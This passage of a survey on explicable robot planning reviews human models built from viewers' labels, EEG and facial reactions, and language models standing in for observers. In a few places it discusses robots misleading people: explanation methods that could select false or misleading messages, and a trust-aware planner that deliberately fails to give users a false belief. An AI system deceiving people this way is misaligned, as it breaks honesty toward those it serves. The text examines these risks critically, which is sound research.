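People who received messages for all types ended with more unexpected steps than the others, even though those messages should have left nothing unexplained. These people may have missed the facts they needed among ones they didn't need. This result supports keeping explanations short, but it only weakly supports learning the types, because the labeling models came from simulated observers and the briefings made participants fit them. Soni and colleagues want to relax the assumption that everyone belongs to one of a fixed set of types.

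### Labels from earlier viewers

The method moves the work of answering questions from the person receiving the explanation to people who labeled the robot's behavior beforehand. This suits a company whose warehouse has hundreds of new employees better than a family with one household robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* also avoids representing the human model explicitly, but it uses a language model to predict the differences instead of learning from earlier users' labels.

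Even in a warehouse, the labels may not stay useful for long. In the 2019 study, the tree described each step by the robot's grid coordinates, its action and whether it slipped, which worked because the racks and the station never moved. If the company rearranged the building, a learned rule such as "people are surprised when the robot enters this cell" would be wrong for the new layout. Features like "the robot moves away from its destination" might transfer better, but someone would have to choose them.

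Collecting labels also changes what participants know. Someone who has learned the inspection rule can't unlearn it, so each participant can follow only one path through the sets of messages. Soni and colleagues avoid this problem by asking hypothetical questions, such as whether a step would make sense to someone who had received certain messages. They used simulated observers to answer these questions. People might find the questions hard, since they would have to predict their own reaction to a fact while reading it.

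In return, labeling requires little of people, as Sreedharan and colleagues note. Someone who couldn't drive the warehouse robot and doesn't know what it should have done can still point out the step that surprised her. Researchers have also looked for such reactions in brain activity, so she might not have to mark anything.

### Messages that work without being true

Sreedharan and colleagues point out that nothing in the method requires the messages to be true, and they find the similarity between generating useful explanations and generating lies "rather troubling". The labeling model only predicts whether people will find a step expected, so it has no safeguard against false statements, unlike the search through full human models described earlier.

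Suppose the list in the invented example also contained the false message "the direct route is closed for cleaning", at a cost of 0.5. If the labeling model predicted that people would accept the detour after reading it, the message's total would be 0.5, and the robot would choose it over the inspection rule.

A designer can prevent this by putting only true statements on the list. In the book's version of the method, all messages are facts from the robot model. But a true message can also lead someone to a false belief. Suppose the robot takes a sturdy box to station 1 because its battery is low. If it told the employee that fragile boxes are inspected there, that might satisfy her as well as the real reason, and she would wrongly conclude that the box was fragile. The classifier would count this as a success because she would label every step as expected.

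## Brain and bodily signals of violated expectations

Some observers don't have time to mark a robot's surprising steps. *Evaluating robotic actions*, a study of training for robot-assisted surgery, notes that asking physicians to label a robot's actions adds to their already demanding workload. But an observer's brain reacts within about half a second to something that looks wrong, even if she doesn't report it, and electrodes on her scalp can detect part of that reaction.

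### From scalp voltage to a verdict

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages on the scalp. Poole and Lee (2021) explain in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that these voltages come from many nerve cells receiving signals at the same time. EEG shows changes to within milliseconds but only roughly where in the brain they began.

Two patterns in the recording are useful here:

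- The P300 is a large positive peak about 300 milliseconds after an event. Researchers link it to surprise and attention, and usually produce it by slipping rare events into a stream of common ones.
- An error-related potential follows an error that a person makes or sees. It has a negative peak after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500.

Published pictures of these patterns are usually averages. The one in Poole and Lee's review combines 185 trials from one person, because other brain activity hides the pattern in any single trial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seeing an error shifts the voltage by 5 microvolts, while unrelated activity varies with a standard deviation of 15 microvolts. Averaging 185 trials cuts that standard deviation to about 1.1 microvolts, which makes the shift easy to see. But a robot has only one recording of each step. If errors and correct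 steps were equally common and the noise followed a bell curve, a program that checked one electrode at one moment would classify about 57% of steps correctly.

A classifier improves on this by combining many readings. The software cuts out a short window around the robot's action and filters out slow drifts and other interference. In the simplest case, it then computes a weighted sum of the readings $x$ and reports an error if

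$$w^\top x > c$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the threshold $c$ from labeled recordings. In the invented example, 25 readings with independent noise would raise accuracy to about 80%. Real electrodes share much of their noise, so the gain is smaller. Many recent systems replace the weighted sum with a neural network that outputs the probability of an error.

### Attaching signals to steps of a plan

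Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots*, observed that earlier researchers had mostly used EEG to control robots. They proposed using it at the task level, treating a person's reaction during an action as feedback on the robot's choice of that action. If Fetch tucked its arm, for example, a person's reaction would count as evidence about the tuck step in its plan, not about how its joints moved.

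One system used a commercial EEG headset, and in a demonstration a person stopped a robot arm by blinking. Blinks show up clearly in EEG, but this one was a deliberate command, so it couldn't be used to infer what the person expected. To look for surprise, the researchers had a robot spell a word with lettered blocks and checked for a P300 when it chose a wrong letter. They report "mixed results" and planned to change headsets, because theirs had no electrodes over the central area where the P300 is strongest.

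Another demonstration used slower emotional signals. A robot had to build a tower from three of six blocks, and a person wanted one of the blocks for herself. The robot learned from the total reward

$$R = R^T + R^H$$

where $R^T$ rewards finishing the tower and $R^H$ combines the headset's ratings of excitement (good) and stress (bad). The robot first learned the task alone in simulation, which took about 800 rounds, and then continued with the person. It began to try new behavior in response to her stress, but the learning had convergence problems that the researchers had not solved. Stress is also a poor measure of surprise, since she might be annoyed that the robot took her block even if she fully expected it to.

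The paper proposes a factory where every worker's helmet contains electrodes and every robot can look up the workers' mental states. Chakraborti and colleagues had tried the system on fellow graduate students and were still planning a controlled evaluation with professionals.

### Watching robots succeed and fail

Around the same time, researchers in Freiburg tested whether EEG could show that an observer had seen a robot fail. In *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation*, Welke, Behncke and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of a robot arm that poured orange juice either into a cup or over the table. Five people provided usable data, with at least 720 trials each. Average accuracy was at best about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. In another experiment, 11 people watched two robots try to pick up a ball, and accuracy was about 53%.

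Even the 62% may not reflect surprise. A spill looks different from a full cup, and the classifier could have picked up the brain's response to that difference. The juice also appeared about half a second earlier in the spill videos. Each participant saw the same ten videos about 72 times, with spills in roughly half the trials, so by the end a spill can hardly have violated anyone's expectations.

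In *The role of robot design in decoding error-related information from EEG signals*, Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2018) tested whether a robot's appearance affects how well its failures can be detected from the viewers' EEG. Twelve people each watched at least 800 videos of the small humanoid Nao or a non-humanoid robot lifting or dropping a ball. A neural network detected the failures with a median accuracy of 64.8% for Nao and 64.0% for the other robot, not a significant difference. The set-up matches Welke and colleagues' ball experiment in almost every detail and the recordings are probably the same, so the improvement from 53% likely comes from the neural network.

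The network also identified with 78% accuracy which robot a person was watching. The EEG therefore contained more usable information about the robot's appearance than about whether it had failed. This makes it more plausible that visual differences help classifiers in experiments like these.

In both experiments, the classifier was given the video's start time. A robot at work would need to detect reactions at any time. Kim, Maurus and colleagues (2022) tested something closer to this in *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction*. Their simulated robot announced which of three tools it would choose, then pointed to that tool or to another one. Because of the announcement, the researchers knew what every observer expected and could violate that expectation. The software checked a 0.9-second window of EEG every 0.05 seconds while the arm moved.

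Average balanced accuracy across nine people was 91%, ranging from 80% to 97%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors detected and the share of correct actions left unflagged. The researchers scored only a two-second period in which the arm's direction was already clear, and they didn't use the detections to correct the robot. They suspect accuracy varied because people decided at different moments, some from the direction of the arm and others only once the hand pointed.

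### Brain signals in 2025 and 2026

Detection accuracy has improved since 2017, but the work remains in the laboratory. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 laboratory studies with average accuracies from 54% to 87.2%. The lowest figure came from a test with two people.

One game in their review comes close to explicable planning. A Nao robot looked at one of three objects in a pattern it had chosen, and a person guessed which object it meant. When she guessed wrong, the error signal in her EEG led the robot to change its gaze pattern. Correct guesses rose from 33% to between 70% and 90% within 10 to 40 trials. Some of the gain must come from people learning to read the robot, but the robot also found behavior that people could interpret, even though it had no model of why they had misread it.

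The highest recent figures varied with the cues participants received. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had 12 people each watch 720 trials of an agent moving through a maze. An arrow showed which way the agent should turn, and participants pressed a button when it went the other way. In some conditions, tones or vibrations also signaled whether the turn was right, and these could be misleading. The best classifier reached 91% when all the cues agreed and 82% when a misleading tone accompanied the arrow.

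The researchers, however, centered the EEG window on the button press in trials with an error and on the agent's arrival at the junction in the others. A finger movement therefore appeared in every "error" recording and in no "correct" one, so the classifier may have partly learned to detect the press. The classifier also couldn't run without a press, which by itself already tells the robot that the observer saw an error. One advantage over the Freiburg experiments is that the labels record what participants thought was wrong rather than what the experimenters had scripted.

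Other researchers have used such signals to train robots. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, took existing recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot make errors. For each person, they trained a classifier on the other 11, and most accuracies fell between 70% and 90%, though a few people's were barely above chance. They then rewarded a simulated arm with

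$$r = 1 - p$$

where $p$ is the classifier's probability of an error. Late in training, the arm completed a pick-and-place task 39% of the time. An arm rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions never completed it, and one with a carefully engineered reward managed 54%. But the people whose EEG supplied the reward never saw this arm, so the result shows that an arm can learn from a signal this noisy, and not that it learned what anyone expected of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) appears to use the same recordings and is not independent evidence.

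### Faces, speech, gaze and skin

Cameras and microphones can detect people's reactions without touching them. In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot arm that monitors its partner's face and speech. If the partner seems to react while the arm is moving or up to three seconds afterward, the arm pauses and asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the partner says yes, the system temporarily becomes less sensitive to their facial expressions.

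Fourteen people worked with this monitoring robot and fourteen with a version that relied on them to report errors. In an assembly task, the monitoring robot took 9.0 seconds on average to detect an error, and the other version took 11.2. The monitoring robot dealt with every error that people noticed, but facial and spoken reactions accounted for only 38.5% of its detections in the assembly task and 53.8% in a packing task. People had to tell it about the rest. Those working with it also reported errors sooner than those working with the other version, possibly because its questions had invited reports.

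Outside the laboratory, reactions are just as frequent and harder to interpret. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people. All but one of its 43 errors drew some reaction, but people also reacted when nothing had gone wrong:

| Reaction | Share of 43 errors | Share of 39 interactions, outside errors |
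|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because interactions lasted more than five minutes on average, which gave people more time to smile than a single error did. Still, a smile is weak evidence of an error. A grimace is much stronger evidence, but four out of five errors didn't produce one. People took an average of 19 seconds to react, with wide variation, and by then a robot may be several steps further on.

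Some participants also reacted when the robot got something right. The robot had failed to pick up a capsule on an earlier visit, and when it succeeded, one person said "oh it worked this time". For an error detector, that reaction would be a false alarm, but a planner could use it as evidence that the person had expected the robot to fail.

There is less evidence on gaze and skin response. Stiber and colleagues suggest that a person's gaze direction could show which object looked wrong to them, which a brain signal can't do. Achanccaray and colleagues list eye tracking and skin response among the signals researchers use to monitor states such as stress and fatigue. Those states build up over minutes and have many causes, so they are hard to trace to one step of a plan.

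### When surprises are rare

Experimenters make robots fail often so that they can collect enough examples. In most of the studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the robot erred in 20% to 35% of trials. A working robot should surprise people less often, which will make its alarms less reliable.

Suppose that 5% of a robot's steps surprise the observer, and that a detector catches 75% of the surprises but wrongly flags 20% of the other steps. By Bayes' rule,

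$$P(\text{surprise} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.75}{0.05 \times 0.75 + 0.95 \times 0.20} \approx 0.16$$

The table shows the same numbers as counts over 2,000 steps. The last column assumes a second detector with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first's.

| | Steps | One alarm | Two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | 100 | 75 | 56 |
| Not surprising | 1,900 | 380 | 76 |
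| Share of alarms that are right | | 16% | about 42% |

If a third of the steps were surprising, as in the 2022 pointing experiment, a single alarm from this detector would have a 65% chance of being right. A better detector helps, but if only 5% of steps were surprising, even one that caught 91% of surprises and wrongly flagged 9% of other steps would have only about 35% of its alarms right.

Independent alarms are also hard to get. If a door slams while Fetch tucks its arm, the noise may affect both the observer's facial expression and her EEG, and two classifiers applied to the same EEG will often make the same mistake. Several observers would help only if they didn't react to each other, and in the coffee study one person's reaction often set off the rest of the group. If the robot repeats the step to get another reading, the observer may get used to the step.

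The absence of an alarm is more informative. In the example, it lowers the probability of surprise from 5% to 1.6%. But this assumes the observer is paying attention, and two studies in Achanccaray and colleagues' review found weaker error signals in people who were bored or had a demanding second task.

Whether 16% is good enough depends on how the robot uses its alarms. An alarm that is right 16% of the time would be a poor reason to abandon a plan, and if alarms replaced people's own labels in training a labeling model, five out of six "unexpected" labels would be wrong. Such an alarm may be enough to justify a short question, and Stiber, Taylor and Huang's robot used its alarms this way. Their participants mostly liked the questions, even when nothing was wrong, but each worked with the robot for less than an hour. A robot with the rates above would ask about 23 questions every 100 steps,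 and 19 of them would be unnecessary.

### Which belief was wrong

A robot with a reliable alarm could detect that something violated the observer's expectations, and roughly when. To choose an explanation, it also needs to know which belief was responsible. If the alarm goes off as Fetch tucks its arm, three of the eight observer models described earlier fit. In two of them, the observer thinks moving requires neither a tucked arm nor a lowered torso, and the right explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. In the third, she thinks moving requires only a lowered torso and that tucking doesn't lower it, so she needs a different explanation.

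Timing can help to separate these cases, because an observer with the third model should react again when Fetch drives off without crouching. The robot can also combine an alarm with the probabilities it already assigns to the models, so an alarm is more credible on a step that the robot already had reason to think would look odd. If all eight models are equally likely beforehand, one alarm from the detector in the example raises the combined probability of the three from 37.5% to 69%, but it doesn't favor any of the three over the others.

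The robot may also have made a mistake. The coffee robot sometimes dropped a capsule by accident. It also took two cups for one drink on purpose, so that the cup wouldn't be too hot, and some participants thought this was an error. Both can produce the same frown, so a frown alone doesn't show whether the robot needs to fix a mistake or explain its action. The robot's sensors could help tell the two apart, since a surprise is more likely to come from the person's beliefs if every step went as planned.

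People's comments are more specific than brain signals. One participant in the coffee study distrusted the robot because it fetched the capsule first, when she would have started with the cup. No EEG classifier described here could recover that expectation about the order of steps. People in groups volunteered details like this for 96% of errors, but people on their own did so for only 15%, presumably because they had nobody to talk to.

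### Calibration, equipment and privacy

Brain responses differ between people, so most of these systems need training data from each user. The 2022 study trained each person's classifier on 378 labeled episodes, a third of them errors. Collecting such data also affects the beliefs the robot is meant to measure, because someone who has watched a robot point to the wrong tool more than a hundred times will expect it to make mistakes. Training on other people's recordings avoids this, but the resulting classifiers hardly work for some users.

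The equipment is also cumbersome. Welke and colleagues used 128 gel-filled electrodes in a shielded cabin, and sessions lasted five to seven hours. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) tested a lighter device, a neckband with two infrared cameras that reconstructs the wearer's facial expression from below the chin. The wearer calibrates it by copying a set of movements for about five minutes. They report that it detected reactions to videos of human and robot failures better than methods based on an ordinary camera. They excluded five of their 30 participants, some because the cameras were poorly positioned or large earrings interfered with the images.

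Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than comfort. To detect whether one step looked odd to someone, a robot has to record their brain activity or face continuously, and the recording can reveal much more. Chakraborti and colleagues chose factories for their proposal partly because employers there can require workers to wear the equipment. Their dashboard displays workers' stress and engagement, and they recommend it to floor managers for monitoring the workspace. Workers can't easily refuse, and Achanccaray and colleagues point out that performance monitoring puts psychological pressure on them. That pressure could distort the signals the robot relies on.

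The coffee study gave people more control. Tape on the floor marked the recording area, signs explained what the cameras recorded, and the system didn't store video from the camera that detected approaching people. A headset could go further by processing the EEG itself and sending the robot only the time of each alarm, which is all the planner needs.

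## Language models as stand-ins for human observers

A large language model learns to predict the next word from huge amounts of text. Much of that text is about what people do and what surprises them, so a robot could describe its plan in words and use the model to predict how a person would react. Researchers call a model used this way a human proxy. It needs no labels, brain recordings or answers from the person, which would make it the easiest source of a human model so far, provided that its answers match people's.

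Researchers have given language models three different jobs:

| Job | A question about Fetch | What the robot gets |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a reaction | If Fetch tucks its arm, will she wait or step in? | A probability for each reaction |
| Judging a plan | Would she find the tucking odd? | A rating, or a yes or no |
| Locating a disagreement | She asks why Fetch can't drive. What doesn't she know? | A fact to tell her |

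### Predicting how someone will react

Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, used language models without training them on any data from the task. They wanted the probability of a person's reaction or mental state $z$, given the situation $s$ and the history $h$ of the interaction, and approximated it by

$$p(z \mid s, h) \approx p_{\text{LM}}(z \mid x), \qquad x = f(s, h)$$

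where $f$ turns the situation and history into a text prompt. The prompt ends in a multiple-choice or rating question, and $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability that the language model gives to each answer.

They compared a version of GPT-3.5 and the smaller FLAN-T5 with human answers in three datasets. Each dataset also had a purpose-built model trained on human data. The table shows the errors, which are measured differently in each row. Lower is better.

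| Dataset | What people judged | GPT-3.5 | FLAN-T5 | Purpose-built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANNERS-DB | Whether a household robot's action is socially appropriate | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| Trust-Transfer | How far they trust a robot after watching it do two tasks | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
| SocialIQA | Why people in short stories act as they do, and what follows | 27.8% | 18.1% | 34.0% |

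These are good results for models with no task-specific training. Zhang and Soh could not check whether the training text included the datasets. They think this is unlikely for SocialIQA, and they wrote the prompts for the two robot datasets themselves.

The averages don't show that GPT-3.5 was too certain and FLAN-T5 was not certain enough. Fifteen people had rated each MANNERS-DB scene, so Zhang and Soh could compare the spread of their ratings with the spread of each model's probabilities. Measured by entropy, GPT-3.5's spread was only about half as wide as people's, and FLAN-T5's was wider than people's.

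Both models also reasoned poorly about space. Zhang and Soh selected 56 scenes in which a vacuuming or mopping robot would clearly invade someone's personal space, although the language model had rated the action appropriate. When asked directly whether the robot's working area intruded on anyone, both models got all 56 wrong. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 answered 15 correctly. In one wrong answer, it correctly gave the nearest person's distance from the robot as 0.53 meters but concluded that a working area of 2 meters would not reach them.

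The format of the prompt also affected accuracy. On Trust-Transfer, FLAN-T5 tended to repeat a person's initial trust rating as the final one. Zhang and Soh suspected this happened because the prompt listed the initial ratings in the same format as the new question. Changing the format cut the error from 0.211 to 0.165, which removed most of the gap between FLAN-T5 and the other models.

### Planning with predicted reactions

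A planner can ask a language model how a person would respond to each possible robot action, and choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Zhang and Soh first tried this on a simulated task in which a robot clears bottles, a can and a wine glass from a table while a person decides whether to step in. The robot never fails, but the person doesn't know that. The best GPT-3.5 planner averaged 6.17 points over 10,000 runs, the same as an earlier planner with a custom model of trust. Software played the person, so the results don't show how real people would respond.

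In the other task, sixty-five human participants watched videos of a robot arm passing dirty kitchen utensils, and chose each time whether to let it pass the next one or get it themselves. The robot could pass a spatula, a whisk and scissors, but would always drop the knife. Participants didn't know this either. If someone let the robot pass the spatula and the whisk, the planner with the language model had it offer the scissors by the wrong end, so that the person would trust the robot less by the time it reached the knife.

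Of the 32 people who saw the robot that used a language model to account for trust, 9 let it pass the knife. Of the 33 who saw a robot that ignored trust and never failed on purpose, 21 let it pass the knife. The average score was −1.88 with the language model and −4.24 without it (p = 0.042). This is evidence that a robot should take trust into account, but it doesn't show that doing so requires a language model, because the other robot had no human model. A single handwritten rule, that trust grows with each success, might have produced the same plan.

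The deliberate failure also led people to an accurate belief about the knife by giving them a false belief about the scissors. A planner that scores only people's reactions does not penalize this, just as the labeling model described earlier had no safeguard against false messages.

The language model's predictions were wrong for five participants. They didn't let the robot pass the whisk, so the planner predicted that they wouldn't trust it with the knife, and it offered the knife next. All five let the robot pass it. They explained that the knife's handle resembled the spatula's, which the robot had managed, while the whisk's handle was shorter and looked harder to grip. The human model didn't account for the objects' shapes.

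Predicted reactions can also help a robot infer what someone has in mind. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, a 2026 paper, describes a robot that builds a structure with a partner whose target it can't see. For each candidate target, a language model generates actions the partner might take, then compares them with what the partner has done. Brooks and Szafir's method for inferring beliefs about a robot also compared predicted actions with observed ones. A language model could supply the predictions for that method if its predictions were good enough.

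### Judging whether a plan looks odd

For explicable planning, the robot needs a judgment about its own behavior. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave several language models the questions from three earlier studies. In one study, people had watched robots get into difficulty, for example by knocking a box off a table, and rated what the robot should do next, such as apologize, explain why it happened or carry on. GPT-4's ratings, based on written descriptions, had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with people's. In another study, people had rated how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviors were, and the correlation was 0.83.

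The remaining study tested whether people judge the same behavior differently when a robot does it than when a human does. No model's answers correlated strongly with people's. GPT-4 may therefore have captured what people find surprising in general, but not what they find surprising in a robot. Fetch needs the robot-specific judgments, because it has to tuck its arm before it moves and people don't.

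A rank correlation also ignores the overall level of the ratings. The language models rated behavior as more desirable than people did, and gave especially high ratings to the robot announcing what it was doing or about to do. A robot that spoke whenever such a rating passed a fixed threshold would talk more than people want. Replacing the descriptions with the original videos reduced agreement with people, partly because the vision version of GPT-4 correctly described fewer than half of the videos.

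Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested language models as stand-ins for human observers on the kinds of behavior that human-aware planners try to produce. They wrote 20 situations, one for each of four behavior types in five domains (Fetch, two grid worlds, a rescue mission and a shipping port). Each description defined the behavior type and asked whether the robot's plan, or in one domain the layout of the grid, fitted it. They asked 100 people, 20 per domain, and put the same questions to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

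| Behavior type | Meaning | People who gave the researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | Close to what the observer expects | 44% |
| Legible | Narrows down which goal the robot has | 80% |
| Predictable | Narrows down how the plan will continue | 83% |
| Obfuscatory | Leaves several goals possible | 75% |

The first row matters most here. Verma and colleagues designed its plans to look odd, but the plans were judged not odd in more than half of the answers. In the Fetch description, the robot tucks its arms, lowers itself, picks up the block and moves. Only 6 of the 20 participants called this inexplicable.

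This is close to the check on designers' guesses that earlier studies lacked, because nobody had told these participants what Fetch needs to do before it drives. The sample is small, and a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 15% to 52%. People who read a description may also react differently from people who watch the robot, perhaps because they assume that any step in a written description is there for a reason. Still, researchers have used Fetch's tucking as an example of puzzling behavior since 2017, and this evidence suggests that it may not puzzle most people.

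GPT-4 classified Fetch's plan as inexplicable, as the researchers had, but its written explanation falsely claimed that the block was already where it needed to be. Participants rated that explanation 2.4 out of 5 on average. GPT-4's explanations for each of the other three behavior types averaged 4 or more.

### Whether GPT-4 matched people

Verma and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's answers to the plain questions align with people's. They base this on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The gap was 0.04, well below their cutoff of 0.294 for a sample of 20. But a result below the cutoff only means that the test didn't detect a difference. A gap of 0.29 would also have passed, and that is too large to call alignment, since it could mean that one group was right 70% of the time and the other 41%.

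The test also doesn't match answers by situation. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, GPT-4 could be right in exactly the situations where most people were wrong, and the gap could still be zero. Fetch's tucking is one such mismatch. A robot queries its proxy about a particular plan, so the proxy needs to agree with people on each plan.

In the same test, GPT-4's answers were 0.3 away from the researchers' own. Verma and colleagues' cutoffs are 0.294 at the 5% level and 0.356 at the 1% level, so this distance is acceptable at the 1% level but not at the 5% level. They mistakenly treat it as acceptable at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

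### An observer who can't see the robot

Verma and colleagues then changed the questions in ways that should be easy to handle. In one version, they added an irrelevant detail, such as a label on the robot that reads "Not a Legible Agent". GPT-4 got fewer answers right for all four behavior types.

In another version, they added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot acting, and included "can't say" as an extra answer, which they counted as correct. GPT-4 failed in 19 of the 20 cases. The prompt described the plan in full, and GPT-4 answered as though the observer had read it too. This is a serious failure for a proxy, because the robot uses it to find out how things look to someone who lacks the robot's information.

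To see how people cope with such changes, the researchers showed 20 other people videos of a real Fetch picking up a block and moving left, toward one of two possible goals. With a clear view, 90% said the movement revealed the goal. When Fetch wore a label with print too small to read, 85% said so. When the researchers blurred the video, 75% chose "can't say" and 25% chose "no".

That "no" is defensible, because a plan nobody can see doesn't reveal a goal. The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4, which had read a sentence about an observer's view, while people experienced the blur themselves. The researchers also tested people on only one of the 20 altered situations, so nobody knows how people would have done on the other 19. The results for the vision version of GPT-4 are harder to defend. The researchers gave it four different selections of frames from the blurred video, and it never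 chose "can't say", even though in three of the four cases it also answered that it couldn't clearly see the robot.

They also asked each question ten times at the highest randomness setting, and GPT-4's answers kept switching between yes and no. This is weak evidence, since that setting makes answers vary and a robot would not need it.

### Newer models

These results come from models that are now several generations old. Reruns of the 20 situations on models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, so it is unclear whether newer models still fail with the unseen robot.

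Related tests give some reason to expect improvement. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), agents based on GPT-5 formed accurate beliefs about an opponent at every level of recursion. A model standing in for a human observer needs at least two levels, since it has to estimate what the observer thinks the robot is doing. But an opponent's past choices give a model more evidence than a robot has when it meets someone new.

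*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, concludes that language models match people on static tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. It describes the connection between a model's representations of beliefs and its planning as brittle and often dependent on an explicit prompt. A planner that queries a proxy at every step supplies such a prompt, so this weakness may matter less for a proxy than for a language model that controls the robot directly.

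High scores on static tests can also have other causes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports the criticism that GPT-4's training text probably included many of the published tests. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) notes that someone can pass the best-known test without attributing beliefs. In that test, Sally puts an object away, somebody moves it while she is out, and the test-taker is asked where she will look for it. The test-taker can answer correctly just by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them.

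Such a rule could predict that an observer expects Fetch to drive off with its arm out. To choose an explanation, the robot also needs to know how her expectation would change if she learned that driving requires a tucked arm. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests an ability closer to this, namely whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 can plan and act to bring about beliefs in others.

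### Finding the disagreement behind a question

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* gives a language model a narrower job. A user in a wheelchair with a robot arm asks why the robot can't do something, and the system looks for the point on which her beliefs and the robot's differ. The rule-based dialogue described earlier does this with formal messages, whereas here the user can phrase the question as she likes. The paper distinguishes five kinds of divergence:

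| Kind of divergence | What the user assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object, general | The robot knows this kind of object | It has no entry for pineapples |
| Object, specific | The robot has located this object | It hasn't detected the purple mug |
| Action, general | The robot can do this kind of action | It never learned to cut |
| Action, specific | The robot can do this action now | It must grasp the thermos before pouring |
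| False divergence | The robot can't do this | It can |

The language model first picks out the action and object in the question. The system then searches the robot's own records in four steps:

1. It looks for the object in the database of things the robot knows. If the object isn't there, the robot says so.
2. It checks whether the action is available now. If it is, there is no real disagreement.
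3. It looks for the object among those the robot has located in the room.
4. It looks for the action in a list of blocked actions, each stored with its missing preconditions. If the action is on the list, the robot names what is missing. If not, the system concludes that the robot never learned the action.

The language model matches the user's words to the robot's labels, then phrases the reply using facts from the robot. This avoids much of the guesswork in the other two jobs, but the system learns little about the user beyond what her question implies. It could tell her that Fetch can't drive because its arm isn't tucked, but not why Fetch tucked its arm, because it only handles questions about things the robot can't do. The researchers leave explanations of why a plan is optimal to future work.

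The user can also reject the explanation, since the robot may be wrong. If it says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, and the user replies that the drawer is closed, the system corrects the robot's record. If the robot has overlooked an object, a model that handles images and text checks the camera picture and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the system adds the object to the robot's records and asks the user to steer the arm toward it, which gives the robot the object's position. The user can't fix gaps in the robot's general knowledge this way, because teaching it a new object or skill often takes an expert.

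Corrections work well when the user is right, but when she is wrong about the drawer, the system copies her mistake into the robot's model.

### How well the search worked

The researchers tried the system on the real robot, giving the commands themselves, and it answered every question correctly. They also ran 40 recorded episodes three times each through a simulated copy of the robot. The language model was Mistral-Small-3.2, which is small enough to run on a workstation beside the robot.

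| Task | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explain that the robot hasn't located an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explain which precondition is missing | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggest how to recover when the robot hasn't located an object | 16 | 78.1% |

The same model did considerably worse on all three tasks without access to the robot's records, so common sense and a camera picture were not enough to explain what the robot couldn't do.

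Many of the errors came from names. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. With a short dictionary of such terms, accuracy on missing preconditions rose to 92.4%, a gain of four or five answers out of 33. The researchers had found the problem in these same episodes, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Descriptions could also mislead the model. In one early trial, it took a green apple as evidence that the "greenish mug" was present.

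One of the researchers and Mistral-Small itself judged the answers, and the reported accuracy is the average of their verdicts. The two agreed closely, but they compared each answer with a script the researchers wrote. No users took part, so the figures don't show whether the system found the belief that prompted a real person's question.

### Ranking possible beliefs by plausibility

If several differences could explain someone's surprise, a language model might help decide which is most likely. In *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023) note that a search algorithm treats all changes that solve a planning problem as equally good, although some make much more sense than others. If furniture and walls block a robot vacuum's path, someone could reasonably move a chair but not a wall.

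In one study, researchers deleted one to four facts from the starting situations of planning problems and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the most reasonable repair. When GPT-4 had to make an unsolvable problem solvable, 71% of its 564 repairs worked, and about a third of those were reasonable. When it had to make a particular plan workable, which is more like explaining a robot's plan, 88% of 563 repairs worked, and 54% of those were reasonable. Results varied widely between domains. In a standard delivery domain, 11 of 66 working repairs were reasonable, compared with 77 of 89 in a simplified version of it.

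Caglar and colleagues alone decided which repairs were reasonable. They describe explanation as a related problem but didn't test it. Likely changes to the world can also differ from likely beliefs. For example, nobody can remove Fetch's need to lower its torso, but an observer could very plausibly have never heard of it.

A language model could still usefully give each of the eight models of Fetch's observer a starting probability, and a planner could then work out which explanation succeeds in the most likely models. If the language model ranked them badly, Fetch would waste some of the observer's time, but the facts it told her would still be true. Caglar and colleagues recommend a similar combination, in which a language model proposes changes and a separate program checks whether each one works.

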